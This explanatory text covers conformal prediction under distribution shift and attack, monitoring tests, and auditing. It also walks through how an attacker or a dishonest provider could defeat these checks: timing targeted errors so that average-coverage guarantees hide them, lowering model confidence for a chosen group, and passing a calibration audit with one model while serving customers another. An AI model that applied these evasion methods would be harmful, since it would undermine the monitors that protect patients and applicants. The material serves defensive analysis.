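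Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. When they drew test cases mostly from one part of the data, coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 82.2%. The correct weights raised it to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between trials than it had without the shift, because a few heavily weighted cases strongly influenced the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, the 19 weighted scans in the example provide about as much information as 15 unweighted ones.

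The hospital has to know the weights, or estimate them accurately from a large number of unlabelled scans. As *KMM-CP* (2026) notes, the method also assumes that every kind of input seen now could have appeared in the calibration data. Finally, the chance of a tumour given a particular scan must not have changed. An attack on scans can break all these conditions. The hospital can't estimate how common perturbed scans are if it can't recognise them, and its calibration data contain none. A scan that looks a certain way may also be more likely to come from a patient with a tumour than before the attack.

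### Limiting the damage from an unknown change

If the hospital doesn't know how its patients have changed, it can still give recent calibration cases more weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage any change can cost. For independent cases and weights chosen in advance,

lost coverage ≤ 2 × (d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + dₙwₙ).

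Here wᵢ is calibration case i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance (defined earlier) between the population that case came from and the new patient's population.

Suppose the population drifts slowly, so that each step back in time adds 0.0001 to the distance. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, coverage can fall by at most 10 percentage points. If each case instead gets 1% less weight than the one after it, coverage can fall by at most 2 points. However, this weighting makes the threshold noisier, because the weighted cases estimate it only about as precisely as 200 equally weighted ones would.

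After a sudden change, the same weights limit the loss to 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of calibration cases collected since the change. This limit is useless at first, when the hospital needs it most. It is still 37 percentage points after 100 cases and falls to 5 points after 300.

Barber and colleagues tried the weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 85.2% of the true values, and weighted ones covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data, which makes the cases exchangeable, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%.

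Weighting does little against an attacker who alters new scans but not the calibration scans. All the calibration scans are then equally far from the attacked scan, so no choice of weights brings the threshold closer to the right value.

### Adjusting the error rate after every case

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the data at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the error rate change with each case t:

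α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)).

The target α stays fixed, while α(t) is the rate used to calculate the threshold for case t. The value err(t) is 1 if the list omitted the true answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a list that omits the true answer lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes later lists longer, and a list that includes it raises the rate by 0.001.

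The guarantee follows from this rule. If α(t) falls below 0, the next list contains every diagnosis, so it can't be wrong and α(t) rises. If α(t) goes above 1, the next list is empty, so it must be wrong and α(t) falls. No step is larger than γ, so α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

α(T + 1) = α(1) + γT × (α − average error),

and therefore

average error − α = (α(1) − α(T + 1))/(γT).

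Since α(T + 1) can't leave its range, the average error can differ from the target by at most

(the larger of α(1) and 1 − α(1), plus γ)/(γT).

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000. The argument doesn't depend on where the cases come from, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker sees every threshold and chooses every case.

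The 9.1-point figure applies only to an error rate that is too low. The average error rate can exceed 10% only if α(T + 1) is below α(1), and α(T + 1) can't be below −0.01. After 1,000 cases, the excess is therefore at most 0.11/10, or 1.1 points.

| Cases | Lowest possible average error | Highest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed error rate had clearly failed on them. The adaptive method kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They set the step size γ to 0.005 because larger steps, though faster to react, make the intervals fluctuate more.

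### What the average leaves unprotected

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the adaptive guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it applies only on average over the stream of cases, which means it guarantees nothing about any particular patient.

Suppose every tenth patient has a tumour, and an attacker removes "tumour" from those patients' lists. The nine correct lists in between raise α(t) by a total of 0.009, and the wrong one lowers it by the same amount, so the rule never makes a lasting correction. Coverage is exactly 90%, but no patient with a tumour gets a list that includes it.

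The lists can also meet the target without being informative, if 90% of them include every possible answer and the rest are empty. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) found in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that the adaptive method can do almost this. They gave it 5,283 cases in which each score was slightly higher than the last, so a threshold based on past scores was always too low. Most of its intervals had the maximum width, 2, and the occasional shorter ones were wrong. The average width was 1.839, although about 0.5 would have been enough.

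The update also requires the true answer. A stock trader learns it the next day, but a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result. If the hospital reads 50 scans a day and results take 30 days, an attacker can affect 1,500 patients before the first correction.

Some true answers are never found, and they may be the ones that matter most. Suppose the hospital takes biopsies only when "tumour" is on a patient's list. If an attacker removes "tumour" from the list, nobody looks for the tumour, and the hospital may record the list as correct. The measured error rate then falls, so the rule shortens later lists, which makes further tumours easier to miss. To avoid this, the hospital would have to follow up a random sample of patients, whatever their lists contained.

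### Guarantees for groups and thresholds

Bastani and colleagues propose a stronger method, MVP, whose coverage approaches the target within each group the hospital names. The groups can overlap, so a 35-year-old smoker can count as both a smoker and a patient under 40. Within each group, coverage also approaches the target for each range of thresholds. This rules out mixing full and empty lists, because coverage would be 100% at the highest threshold, which produces the full lists, and 0% at the lowest, which produces the empty ones.

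MVP divides the possible thresholds into ranges, 40 in most of the experiments. For each group and range, it keeps a tally that rises by 0.1 after a correct list and falls by 0.9 after a wrong one. Suppose patients under 40 have had 50 lists with thresholds in one range, and 10 of these were wrong. The tally is 40 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = −5, so coverage in that range has been too low. For a new patient, MVP combines the tallies of all the patient's groups. It finds two neighbouring ranges between which the combined tally changes sign and randomly picks a threshold just below or at their boundary. If coverage has been too low in every range, it uses the highest threshold.

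On the sequence of rising scores, MVP's average width was 0.526. In another test, Bastani and colleagues sorted trading days into 20 overlapping groups and added a different amount of noise to each group. Both methods had about 90% coverage overall. MVP also came close to 90% in each group, while the adaptive method fell short in most groups, sometimes by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 20 groups and 40 ranges, the proven limit on the coverage error is still above 100 percentage points after 10,000 cases in a single group and range, and the error can't be larger than 100 points anyway. Bastani and colleagues believe the limit's dependence on the number of groups and ranges comes from their analysis rather than the algorithm. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't concentrate the scores on a single value, which the hospital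 can ensure by adding a little random noise to the scores.

MVP still needs the true answer after every case, and the groups can depend only on what the hospital knows beforehand. "Patients under 40" is a possible group, but "patients with a tumour" isn't, so the attacker who removes "tumour" from every tenth list could still succeed. If groups depend on the scan, an attacker may also be able to move a patient to another group. Groups based on age or on the scanner used are harder to manipulate.

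### How many labelled cases reveal an attack

A hospital that doesn't want to change its thresholds can simply check whether coverage has fallen. Suppose it promises 90% coverage and wants to notice a fall to 86%, about the size of the overall fall in Hu and Su's attack on the least confident questions. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of randomly chosen patients whose true diagnosis it needs is approximately

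n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.86 × 0.14))/0.04]² ≈ 390.

A standard normal variable falls below 1.645 with probability 95% and below 0.842 with probability 80%. With 390 patients, the hospital expects 39 wrong lists and raises the alarm at 49.

The number of labelled cases the hospital needs rises steeply as the attack becomes more selective. If the attacker removes the true diagnosis from the lists of a random 1% of patients, coverage falls only to 89.1%, and the hospital needs about 7,000 labelled cases.

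Checking groups separately can make a targeted attack much easier to detect. In Hu and Su's experiment, coverage on the attacked tenth fell to 52%. Eight labelled cases from that tenth would be enough to detect the drop, with an alarm at three wrong lists. The hospital doesn't know in advance which group an attacker will choose, so it has to watch many groups. If it watches 20 and wants a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%, it needs 15 labelled cases per group and an alarm at six wrong lists in any one group.

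However, a small fall within a group is as hard to detect as a small fall overall. To distinguish 86% from 90% in a group that contains a tenth of the patients, the hospital still needs about 390 labelled cases from that group. If it chooses patients for follow-up at random, it has to follow up about 3,900 patients to get that many cases.

These calculations assume a single check. A hospital that repeats the test on new patients every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed (1 − 0.95¹²).

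### Tests that run continuously

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that can run indefinitely with a fixed risk of ever raising a false alarm. The test works by betting against the assumption of exchangeability.

1. When a patient's true diagnosis arrives, compute its nonconformity score and find p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high. Break ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
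2. Start with a capital of 1 and bet that p will be small, by multiplying the capital by 1.5 − p. A p of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a p of 0.9 by 0.6.
3. Raise the alarm if the capital reaches 100.

If p is equally likely to have any value, the average multiplier is 1, so nobody can expect to profit from the game. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Vovk and colleagues split the capital between betting on low values, betting on high values and not betting, and shift a little of it between the three at each step.

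Suppose an attack gives every patient's true diagnosis a score among the worst 10% of clean scores. The average p is then about 0.05, the capital grows by about 45% per patient, and the alarm comes after about 13 patients. If the attacker does this to only one patient in 20, coverage falls to 85.5%, but the capital shrinks because the losses on ordinary patients outweigh the gains. With the best fixed stake for bets of this kind, the alarm would come after about 1,600 patients. Even someone who knew exactly how the attack changed the scores would need about 460 patients.

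The test also detects attacks more slowly the longer it has run on ordinary patients. After 100 of them, someone who always bets as in step 2 typically has about 1% of the original capital left, and then needs about 25 attacked patients to reach 100, instead of 13. Vovk and colleagues fix this by comparing the capital with its lowest earlier level, a method known as CUSUM. This makes false alarms inevitable eventually, but the threshold controls how often they occur. With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 cases.

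To see how quickly such tests react, they trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then applied them to red wines. The median delay before the alarm ranged from 55 to about 720 red wines, depending on the model and the score. A test that didn't use the ratings, only how far each wine's measurements were from those in the training data, needed 29.

Such a test doesn't need true diagnoses, so a hospital could run it on every scan as it arrives. But it would probably miss small perturbations, which barely change a scan, and it would also flag harmless changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore changes that don't reduce performance, and tests directly for an increase in errors.

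*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. One test monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system reweights the calibration cases, as in weighted conformal prediction. A second test checks whether the reweighted scores are still as expected. In the paper's example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a shift towards young adults requires only new weights. A shift to much older patients than the model was trained on sets off both tests. A new strain that is severe in children sets off only the second, because the patients look the same but their outcomes have changed.

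A small perturbation to the scans would probably look like the new strain, because in both cases the scans look ordinary and the model makes more errors than expected. The hospital couldn't tell from the alarm which had happened, so it would have to compare the scans that reached the model with the originals in the scanner. It would also have to tell physicians which patients to recheck, since a general warning mostly makes people trust a good model less.

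### A provider that lowers its model's confidence

Monitoring by the hospital or the lender doesn't help if the institution doing it is also manipulating the model. The lender described earlier, for example, feigns doubt about applicants it wants to deter. It first trains and calibrates an ordinary model, then trains it further to keep predicting the right answer for most applicants but to give nearly even probabilities for the chosen group.

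Rabanser and colleagues tried this on several kinds of data. The last column of the table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy among cases whose confidence was close to the level the provider had chosen for the group.

| Prediction | Chosen group | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap at the chosen confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan (2% of cases) | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
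| Income | Married, professional job (8%) | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men (23%) | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object | Willow trees (1%) | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so an audit of accuracy would find nothing. Calibration error rose in every case, and in the willow case it rose by 0.116. If willows are 1% of the test images, changing their confidence alone can raise the calibration error by at most about 0.02, so the extra training probably disturbed the model's confidence on other images as well. A more careful provider might avoid this side effect and be harder to catch.

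### Auditing a secret model

If the provider refuses to show its model to an auditor and shares only a list of confidence scores, the auditor can't tell whether the provider made them up. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data.

1. The provider commits to a model, which means that it can't change the model later without detection. The auditor doesn't see the model.
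2. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases that the provider hasn't seen.
3. The provider runs the model on them and proves that each confidence score came from the committed model.
4. The proof sorts the cases into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

Checking each bin separately matters when the group is small. Suppose the reference data contain 1,000 people, including 50 in the chosen group. The model is right for 45 of those 50 (90%) but gives all of them 40% confidence. If everyone else's confidence is perfectly calibrated, the overall calibration error is only 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, but the gap in the group's bin is 50 percentage points if nobody else is in it.

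Ordinary uncertain cases in the same bin can make the measured gap smaller. Suppose the bin also contains 50 people from outside the group, for whom 40% confidence is correct. The model is then right for 45 + 20 = 65 of the 100 people, and the gap is 25 points. If the reference data include only five people from the chosen group, the gap falls to about 4.5 points. If they include none, the gap is zero and the lender passes. Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed members of the group from their reference data. An auditor therefore has to guess which groups a provider might target and include enough people from each.

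The resources required depend heavily on model size. Rabanser and colleagues measured them for small models on a laptop and estimated them for the image models. The totals for 1,000 cases are calculated from their per-case figures.

| Model | Time per case | Data sent per case | Time for 1,000 cases | Data for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 0.42 seconds | 2.8 MB | 7 minutes | 2.8 GB |
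| Income | 0.73 seconds | 4.8 MB | 12 minutes | 4.8 GB |
| Age from a photograph (estimate) | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB | 3.9 days | 1.27 TB |

An audit of a lender's small model is practical, and a four-day audit of an image model may be acceptable once a year. But the lender could pass the audit with one model and use another for its customers. To rule that out, it would have to prove that its everyday scores also come from the audited model. For an image model, this proof would take more than five minutes per answer, which is too slow for many uses.

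Failing the calibration audit doesn't prove dishonesty, since ordinary models can be badly calibrated too. A lender could also pass the audit with an unfair model by making it less accurate for the chosen group until 40% confidence matched 40% accuracy, so the auditor should compare accuracy between groups as well.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. In the instructions, developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. They must also protect the system against outsiders who try to change its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect poisoned training data and inputs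 designed to cause mistakes.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems that meet these standards count as complying with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so developers still have no official standard for measuring robustness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly gave developers more time, but considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive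 from the start.

Article 15 doesn't mention confidence scores or prediction sets. An attack that changes only the confidence of an answer may not count as causing a "mistake", though the broader duty to protect a system's outputs probably covers it. But that duty concerns unauthorised outsiders, so it wouldn't stop a lender from lowering its own model's confidence. Affected applicants would probably have to rely on laws against discrimination, and would first need evidence that the model's low confidence in their cases was artificial.
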